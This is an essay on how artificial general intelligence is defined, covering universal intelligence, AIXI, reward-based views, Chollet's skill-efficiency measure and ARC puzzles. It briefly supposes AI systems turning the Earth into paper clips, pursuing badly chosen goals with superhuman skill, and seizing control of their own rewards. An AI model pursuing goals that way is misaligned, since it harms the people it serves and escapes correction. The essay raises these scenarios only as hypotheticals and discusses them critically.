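# What counts as artificial general intelligence: the competing definitions and why none has settled

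## Where the term came from and what a definition has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that is competent at a wide range of tasks, roughly as a person is. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the largest AI developers, both say they are working towards it, and the British and American governments use the term in policy documents. There is open dispute about what would count as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes disagreement among researchers about what AGI is, the goals and risks people attach to it, and the scientific standing of claims about it.

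Artificial general intelligence has no settled definition partly because of the term's history. Researchers had the goal for more than forty years before anyone gave it this name, and the name caught on as a book title.

### An ambition without a name

The founders of AI research wanted general intelligence from the beginning, and several expected it soon. In the best-known forecast, published in a 1965 book on automation, Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He dates Simon's sentence to 1960 and finds it less bold in context. Simon thought that people would keep their comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face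 service. Machines would be able to do this work, but employers would still have reason to give much of it to people. Any definition of AGI based on economic effects has to deal with the same difference between what machines can do and what they are used for.

The other famous statement is less reliable. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot in California, quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell jokes and get into fights. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic. Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when it appeared and later called it "made up". Muehlhauser lists enough plain errors in the article, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald,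 to make the denial believable. Minsky's own writing is better evidence of what he thought. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm.

The *Life* passage works rather well as a definition, whoever wrote it. It specifies a comparison group (the average person) and a set of tasks that includes reading, manual work and dealing with people, though most later authors left out the manual work.

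Some of the early optimism rested on chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that great chess playing contained the core of human intellectual behaviour, so a program that mastered chess would have most of what it needed for everything else. They were wrong, since a program can beat every human at chess and be unable to do anything else. By the early to mid 1970s, most researchers had realised how hard the general problem was. Nils Nilsson, who had helped to build the robot in Darrach's article, recalled that the field then moved from general problem-solvers to "expert programs", each for one specialised job. One of these, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

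### How a book title became a category

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about the older, broader goal of building machines with general intelligence, and they needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI". He knew it would annoy people because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), specialised AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought the term lacked pizazz but used it anyway. The book came out in 2005 by his account and in 2007 according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*.

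Goertzel had reservations about all three words. "Artificial" suggests a mere tool. "General" is an overstatement, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He wrote that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. In its favour, the phrase recalled psychology's *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

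None of them knew that the phrase was already in print. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, had used it while warning of a new arms race. Unlike the book's editors, Gubrud was worried about a particular kind of machine, so he defined it. His definition covers systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They qualify if they can replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, even if they don't resemble a brain and aren't conscious.

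Legg originally meant the term to name a field of study, not a kind of machine, as he recalled in Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a category of artefact, which, he says, "needs a definition". He wonders whether he should have supplied one at the time. A field can manage with a vague name, as biology does without an agreed definition of life, but such a name is much less useful for deciding whether a particular machine qualifies or predicting when one will.

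Several terms overlap with AGI. A narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent at one task or a small set of tasks. Human-level AI performs as well as a person, though authors differ on which person and which tasks. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for something close to AGI, but philosophers, following John Searle, use it for a claim about whether a machine really has a mind. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most or all domains. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine as able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

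### Four choices

Anyone defining the term has to settle at least four questions, and most published definitions differ because their authors settled them differently.

One thing a definition has to decide is the range of tasks. Simon included any work, even plumbing. Melanie Mitchell (2024), who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in an essay for *Science* that researchers narrowed the definition to "cognitive tasks" after finding it far easier to build a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind accordingly asks for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's definition covers "most economically valuable work", and Mitchell takes "most" to mean that physical jobs are excluded. A definition based on paid work also leaves out unpaid work, such as bringing up one's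 own children. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly that authors present choices like these as technical when they are partly choices about what and who should count.

A definition also has to decide which humans to compare the system with. Legg now uses two standards. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do. He argues that a lower bar would include systems that fail at things we expect anyone to be able to do, while a higher one would exclude many humans. His "full AGI" can do everything human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He places superintelligence above that, and admits that every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

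Authors also differ over what to judge. The simplest option is to judge only whether the system's work is good enough, as Gubrud did when he set consciousness aside. Others look for learning, because they think a system that learns a job has shown more intelligence than one that starts out knowing it. Peter Voss, an early user of the term, made "the ability to learn anything" central. A third group looks at the inner process and asks whether the machine understands what it is doing or only produces what a person who understood would produce.

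Finally, a definition has to set a threshold. Legg sets a severe one. He would assemble a large battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify the system. If it passed, a team with full access to its internals would get a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. Probably no individual person would pass the first stage, because almost everyone is worse than typical at something. The test's "typical" human is therefore a composite. Other authors prefer a series of levels to a single threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports a 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as no longer thinking of AGI as a moment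 in time.

A hypothetical system, Deskhand, shows how much these decisions matter. It has no body, and by the next morning it loses whatever it was taught during the day. On a battery of 1,000 mental tasks from offices and ordinary life, it does at least as well as the median adult on 960 and as well as specialists on 300. If AGI means matching the median adult on at least 95% of mental tasks, judged by the finished work, then Deskhand is AGI. The table changes one choice in this definition at a time, keeping the other choices and Deskhand the same.

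| Choice changed | New requirement | Deskhand's result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Match the median adult on 95% of mental tasks | 96% | Yes |
| Tasks | Add 1,000 manual tasks to the battery | 48% | No |
| Comparison group | Match specialists instead of the median adult | 30% | No |
| What is judged | Learn each task over a month on the job | Forgets every night | No |
| Threshold | Pass all the tasks, not 95% of them | 96% | No |

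Two people could agree on every number in the third column and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Legg says this happens to him. When he asks people why their dates for AGI are so far from his, he finds that they are using a different definition, and in some cases that they agree with him about what is going to happen.

### Seventy definitions of intelligence

All four choices depend on the word "intelligence", which Goertzel found the hardest to define. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They vary widely. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Howard Gardner tied it to solving problems or making products that some culture values, and the computer scientist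 Roger Schank defined it as "getting better over time".

Legg and Hutter argued that many of the collected definitions, suitably interpreted, amount to the same thing in different words, and they picked out three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They held that learning, adapting and understanding need no separate mention, because an agent would need them to succeed in such a wide range of environments.

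Their own list suggests that the summary is one-sided. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers (one of them Legg and Hutter's) but in only two of the 35 from psychologists. A few more psychologists write of purposes or ends, but many of the rest describe adjustment to new circumstances or list abilities such as memory, perception and judgement. The collection is not a random sample, so the count is weak evidence, but it fits what Mitchell reported seventeen years later.

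Mitchell's essay is about this difference between the professions. She writes that people in AI often picture intelligence as an individual agent optimising for a reward or goal, and that they build their systems the same way. Engineers trained AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to win the game and the language model GPT-4 to predict the next word. Most cognitive scientists, by contrast, would deny that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale that one could turn up or down, she says. They would describe a complex mix of general and specialised capabilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. In humans the mix also depends on having a body, on emotions and on other people, and a person's goals come from innate needs and social surroundings instead of being fixed in advance.

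If intelligence is optimising power, a machine might use it to improve its own software and quickly surpass us, or pursue a badly chosen goal with superhuman skill. Mitchell regards both scenarios as speculative because they assume this picture of intelligence. On the other picture, "human-level" describes a set of abilities that suited one species, and there may be no general quantity for a machine to have more of. She later told Science Friday that she is not fond of the term AGI, partly because it assumes that humans have something like general intelligence.

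Her division is probably too neat. She cites no survey of what most cognitive scientists think, and Legg and Hutter's collection includes psychologists on the other side. Arthur Jensen defined intelligence as a general factor running through all types of performance, and a statement signed by 52 experts called it "a very general mental capability". Some AI researchers also leave goals out of their definitions. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

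The definitions do not divide neatly by academic field, but they differ on what intelligence is for. One view is that it serves to reach goals, whatever they are. Another is that it equips its owner to deal with what is new, in which case success at familiar tasks proves little, however many there are. The third view, the rarest in the collection, is that it helps its owner survive and live successfully. The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote of the abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", and the roboticist Kevin Warwick of the ability "to sustain successful life". Mitchell's reference to an evolutionary niche fits this view, since biologists call a trait adaptive if it helps an organism live and reproduce.

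Legg and Hutter's formula can include survival as one more goal. Someone who takes the third answer seriously will object that the need to survive comes first, since living things have goals only because they can die. By that standard, Deskhand could pass all 1,000 of its tasks and be no closer to intelligence, because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

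## Computer science: intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

Computer scientists like defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals partly because they can write it as an equation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took a definition they had distilled from other people's, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and replaced each phrase with a mathematical object. The resulting measure, which they called universal intelligence, can in principle score anything that receives signals and acts on them, whether a person, a fly or a chess computer. It does not refer to human beings, so it is unusually general but cannot be used by itself to determine whether a machine is an AGI.

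### From a sentence to a formula

In the formula, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses whether none, one or both of two tossed coins will land heads. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, an agent that keeps count will notice the bias and switch its guess. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way, as long as somebody can specify when to give a reward.

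A definition meant for every kind of agent can't assume that the agent understands a goal explained in language. Legg and Hutter therefore represent the goal with a reward, a method they borrowed from animal training. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what it has to do to get it.

Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks to it, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to have an adjustable setting for how much the distant future matters, so they admitted only environments whose total reward, over all time, cannot exceed 1. An agent's score in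 an environment is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

The "wide range of environments" became every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so it is impossible to give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight than complicated ones, and measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A row of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop will print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, since no program much shorter than the record itself will do. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. The whole formula is

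Υ(p) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(p, m), summed over all computable environments m,

where p is the agent, V(p, m) is the total reward it can expect in environment m, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter inferred that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, and chose weights under which agents that use it do better on average.

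They derived the formula from Hutter's earlier work on a theoretical agent, AIXI. AIXI starts by assigning every computable environment a probability of being the one it is in, which halves with each additional bit of K. It revises these probabilities after every observation. Before each move, it calculates how much reward every possible course of action would bring in each environment, and takes the action with the best average, weighted by the current probabilities. Since AIXI's starting probabilities are the same as the weights in the formula, no agent can have a higher Υ.

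No computer could run AIXI. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield the plans for a combustion engine. They also note that AIXI cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. They credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) with an extension of the theory that addresses this limitation.

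### Why a narrow agent can win

An example with only three environments shows how the weights work. Agent A earns all the available reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two. Agent B earns half the reward in the simplest environment and all of it in the other two.

| K of the environment | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
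| 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.125** | **0.095** |

A scores higher than B, although most people would call B the more general agent. The simplest environment carries about 80% of the total weight, and B would need to score above 0.74 there to beat A. With equal weights, B would average 0.83 and A 0.33. The formula has no term for the number of environments an agent can cope with, so coping with another environment helps only in proportion to that environment's weight.

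A defender can answer that A is an unrealistic specialist. Legg and Hutter discuss a real one, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which scores very low. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue is useless in all the simpler environments. They rank it below a crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward. A specialist comes out ahead only if its speciality is among the simplest environments, and an agent like B, which gets half marks in one of those, really is bad at something simple. The table's three rows also don't show how many complicated environments there are. There can be as many as 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so doing well in a great many complicated environments adds to an agent's score in a way the table leaves out.

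These answers deal with A fairly well, but they do less to explain why simplicity should matter so much. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which knows nothing about the Earth when it starts. Google's driving software would drive better but do worse at everything unrelated to driving. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

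Legg and Hutter defend Occam's razor with a hypothetical game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes every time, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows, which requires good prior assumptions when experience is not enough. This seems right, but it shows only that an agent needs some prior assumptions, and program length is one of many possible sources of them.

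Genewein and colleagues write that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest, although AIXI would lose many of its optimality guarantees under a strict restriction. Someone would also have to decide which tasks are of human interest, and the formula was attractive because it seemed to make such decisions unnecessary.

### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

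K is not computable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. So nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence with a hidden pattern that passed them all, and that sequence would count as random. The same problem arises for any definition of AGI that consists of a fixed list of tests.

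A practical test needs a substitute for K. One option is Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple. José Hernández-Orallo used it for his C-Test, a set of letter puzzles graded by complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler series. Legg and Hutter call the results from human test-takers intuitively reasonable, but they object that a test-taker's answers don't affect what comes next.

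Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe then designed an interactive test in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010). They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. It begins with very simple environments and short time limits and adjusts both to the candidate's results, so the examiner doesn't need to know beforehand how fast or capable the candidate is. Legg and Veness took a more direct approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used randomly generated programs as environments and averaged the agent's results.

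In an early trial, reported in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified interactive test to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two scored about the same. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that humans might not score especially well, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Small abstract worlds built from random programs make little use of that specialisation. The result could also mean that the test was too crude.

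### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K is defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, because a translator from one machine's language to another's has a fixed length. For many purposes that constant hardly matters, but it can matter here because the formula puts K in an exponent, where ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

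Even a two-bit change in K can matter. Suppose that on another machine the two simplest environments in the table swap K values, so the first has 5 and the second has 3. A's total then falls to 0.031 and B's rises to 0.142. By this measure, B is now more than four times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how badly a poor choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. They mainly use a "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they build a reference machine on which one peculiar environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the reward drops to zero for good. An AIXI built on that machine starts with a strong belief that it is in this environment.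 Following the policy never produces evidence against that belief, so AIXI keeps following it unless the reward it expects from doing so falls close to zero.

An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also some machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter, who invented AIXI, concluded that it is a relative theory of intelligence and that no non-trivial, objective proof of its optimality remained.

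Pure prediction does not have this weakness, because a predictor with bad assumptions sees its mistakes and corrects them, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore argues that AIXI can have no counterpart to the theorem that makes the choice of machine nearly harmless for K. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that forcing the agent to explore helps it escape a bad prior, but the exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to try things it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also does not change the measure, since the weights still depend on the machine.

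Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their contrived machines are unnatural, but there is no principled way to exclude such machines because no one has managed to define a natural one. One attempt was to average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate each other, but no stable average exists. Another idea is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, which still leaves someone to choose the standard. In practice, researchers would probably pick some small, ordinary language, and agents of very different ability would keep their order. That is good enough for a research tool, but it falls short of the original claim that universal intelligence depends on no subjective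 criteria.

### Where the goals come from

In the formula, rewards come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter admitted that this is odd, since in reality rewards do not come from the universe, and the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But if an agent had full control of its rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever. They suggested that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. They thought it would be more accurate to include a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but left it out for convenience.

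*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards in AIXI with a utility function that assigns a value to whole histories of actions and observations. The environment supplies only the observations. A best policy exists if the function is continuous. The goal is now part of the agent, but somebody still has to write the function. Whether that matters depends on what the definition is for. We can judge how good a surgeon is without asking where the wish to operate came from. But someone who thinks that having goals of one's own is part of intelligence will find the formula irrelevant, whatever utility function it uses.

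*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, takes the goal view further by treating reward as the source of intelligence as well as the measure of it. It proposes that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. For example, a squirrel that wants as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and allow for other squirrels, but it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. Legg and Hutter required success in a wide range of environments, whereas Silver and his co-authors suggested that a single reward in one sufficiently complex world might be enough to produce general intelligence.

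"Reward is enough" hypothesises that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence. It supports this with examples instead of a proof, and much depends on what "rich enough" means. It also doesn't specify how long the learning would take or what method would work. Large models have since acquired language mostly in another way. As Genewein and colleagues describe the present recipe, developers first train a model to predict enormous quantities of data, much of it text that people wrote, and then add some reward-based training. Language came mostly from the prediction stage, which doesn't refute the claim that reward would have been enough but does show an alternative. As a definition, the hypothesis has a more basic problem. For any behaviour, one can write a reward that is highest for exactly that behaviour, so "good at maximising reward" excludes nothing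 until someone specifies which rewards and environments count.

### No mark for human level

Even if someone computed Υ for a new system and got 0.6, we would not know whether it was an AGI, because the scale has AIXI at the top but does not mark human level. Legg and Hutter said that a person should do well in extremely simple environments, but that it was difficult to know how well people would do beyond these without experiments.

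Nineteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the formula as background to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that extends far above human level. They define AGI without using the formula, as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to already be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models' abilities are so uneven.

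One proposed bar for superintelligence is that a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The bar includes a date because people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. Most definitions of AGI compare the system with humans without specifying a date or what tools the humans have.

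### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that this kind of incompleteness invalidates most talk about AGI. In its framework, a system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and limits on time, computing power and other resources. The system must also satisfy nine axioms. Five are core requirements (breadth, adaptivity, transfer of learning between tasks, the ability to combine skills, and robustness), and the other four cover autonomy, tool use, well-calibrated confidence and respect for constraints. Breadth, for instance, requires the system to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with at least a set probability.

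The central theorem is that changing only the distribution of tasks can change whether a system counts as an AGI. This is correct but not very surprising, and the proof is short. A system that does one task well and another badly passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. So the claim "this system is an AGI" is underdetermined unless the speaker specifies a distribution or a limited class of them.

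For example, Deskhand, the hypothetical office system that matched the median adult on 960 of 1,000 tasks, passed a 95% threshold because every task counted equally. It would no longer pass if just over 1% of the total weight were taken evenly from all the tasks and added to one of the 40 tasks it failed.

Majumdar goes further and states that arbitrarily small shifts can undo AGI status for any system that fails at something. The proof does not establish this, because it uses a shift larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the tolerance is 5% and a system succeeds at everything in the current distribution, no shift of 5% or less can disqualify it on breadth. The wider the margin by which a system passes, the larger the shift needed to disqualify it. A companion theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, since its proof works only if the definition tolerates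 no failures.

In another theorem, about a finite list of tasks, Majumdar proves that a system's lowest expected score, over all ways of weighting the tasks, equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that every definition needs a distribution, but the equation seems to me to allow a definition without one.

A definition that requires a system to pass every task on a list doesn't need a distribution over tasks, because a system that passes them all passes under any weighting. Legg's test has this form, since a single failure disqualifies a system, but it still needs a list of tasks.

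The last result is about certification. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar applies it to AGI and infers that no procedure can always tell correctly which systems qualify, and that a system cannot reliably certify itself or its improved successors. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, an examiner can run the system on all of them. Even where the theorem does apply, it only rules out a method that is right about every possible program, and nobody needs such a method to gather good evidence about one program.

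So the paper's argument works only against definitions that leave the tasks open. It doesn't rule out Legg and Hutter's formula, because 2^(−K) specifies the weighting once someone has fixed the reference machine. It does apply to Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" until someone lists the tasks. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is closer to complete than it looks, since tasks can be weighted by their monetary value, but the verdict could still depend on which country's economy is used and in which year.

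## Adaptability: intelligence as learning what one was not prepared for

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent collects and ignores how the agent became good at collecting it. Some researchers think how it became good is what matters most. They define intelligence as the ability to learn what one was not prepared for, so a skill one already has is at best indirect evidence of it. If a programmer works out the right moves and writes them into a program, the intelligence was the programmer's. Pei Wang and François Chollet have both based definitions of intelligence on this idea, and Chollet also built a test.

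### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Insufficient knowledge means the system meets problems it has no method for. Insufficient resources mean it can't consider every option before it has to act or remember everything that has happened to it. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, would not qualify, because it needs unlimited computation.

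Bowen Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, tried to turn this idea into a definition most of the field could accept. He defines an AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies "certain principles". An open environment is one that can change fundamentally and in which nobody has specified the problems in advance. Adapting means that, while the environment stays fairly stable, the system's performance tends to improve and its internal state changes in some definite direction.

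A calculator is therefore not intelligent, and neither is a brute-force search program that solves very hard problems, since neither improves with practice. A microbe may be intelligent if it can learn. Xu adds that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence while its developers train it and none when they test it afterwards. That description fits today's language models badly, because although their weights stay fixed in use, they can pick up the rules of a new game within one session. This seems to meet both of his conditions, at least until the session ends.

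Xu deliberately left the "certain principles" unspecified. Neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and engineers can each supply their own account of how intelligence works, or none. This makes the definition easier to agree on, but mostly because people can still disagree about what those two words mean. The definition also has no threshold. It separates systems that adapt from systems that don't, so it could put a microbe and a physicist in the same category.

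A few weeks before he published this definition, Xu replied to Mitchell's essay and its claim that AI researchers tend to picture intelligence as optimising for a goal. This picture leads to worries like Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent system told to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. Xu (2024), in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*, objects that people in the AGI field have long had in mind systems with many goals, which nobody fixes in advance and whose meaning the systems learn from experience. The goals could conflict, and they would compete for limited resources, as a person's do. He concludes that the paper-clip case does not apply to AGI.

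This is right as a point about definitions, since adapting doesn't require a single fixed goal, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Xu's definition doesn't mention the number of goals, so a highly adaptive system with only one would still count as an AGI, and a system that learns its goals may learn bad ones. He concludes only that AGI would not necessarily lead to human extinction.

### Dividing skill by what it cost

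François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted a definition that one could turn into a measurement. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gets out of what it already knew and what it has since experienced. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a scope of tasks, with more weight on the tasks we value more.

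The scope is the set of tasks that count. Chollet uses tasks that people can do, and rejects measuring every possible agent on one absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but worse than a simple rule at finding the longest route. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can do things our ancestors did not evolve to do, such as climbing mountains and playing basketball, but could not survive on Venus.

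Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts. They are measured as the fraction of the shortest program that does the task well enough that the untrained system already supplies, so irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, as a fraction of the same program. If a fast learner has learned all it can after ten of a course's hundred lessons, the other ninety add nothing to its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needs them.

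Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a task's solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If repeating what worked in training is enough to pass, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's score however well the system does. All these fractions depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, just as nobody can calculate universal intelligence.

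Suppose that two systems, Novice and Veteran, each win 90% of their games in a tournament of an unfamiliar card game, and that the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 of those bits. Novice plays twenty practice games, which supply another 300, and has to work out the remaining 600. Veteran's developers generate ten million practice games that cover almost every position, which supply 800 bits and leave Veteran only 100 to work out.

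| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (share of games won) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 1.35 | 0.10 |

Novice and Veteran have identical tournament results, but Novice's figure is 13.5 times Veteran's. Veteran's developers could instead have skipped most of the practice and programmed 700 bits of strategy into it. Its priors would then be 0.8 and its experience 0.1, and its figure would still be 0.10.

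Chollet writes that developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or data. His extreme case is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the present one and returns the stored answer. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game without being able to do anything else. A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

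Someone who needs a card player for tomorrow's tournament has no reason to prefer Novice, but the difference matters when the rules change. Chollet accepts that skill at chess is the right thing to measure if all one wants is a chess machine. He also says that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the "one true" definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a similar position. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

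### Puzzles for people without preparation

The test that Chollet published with the definition is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue shape. The test-taker then gets a new "before" and has to draw the "after" cell by cell, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. The puzzles avoid language and learned symbols. They assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which humans seem to have from birth and which includes basic geometry, small numbers and the expectation that objects persist. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering old ones should not help.

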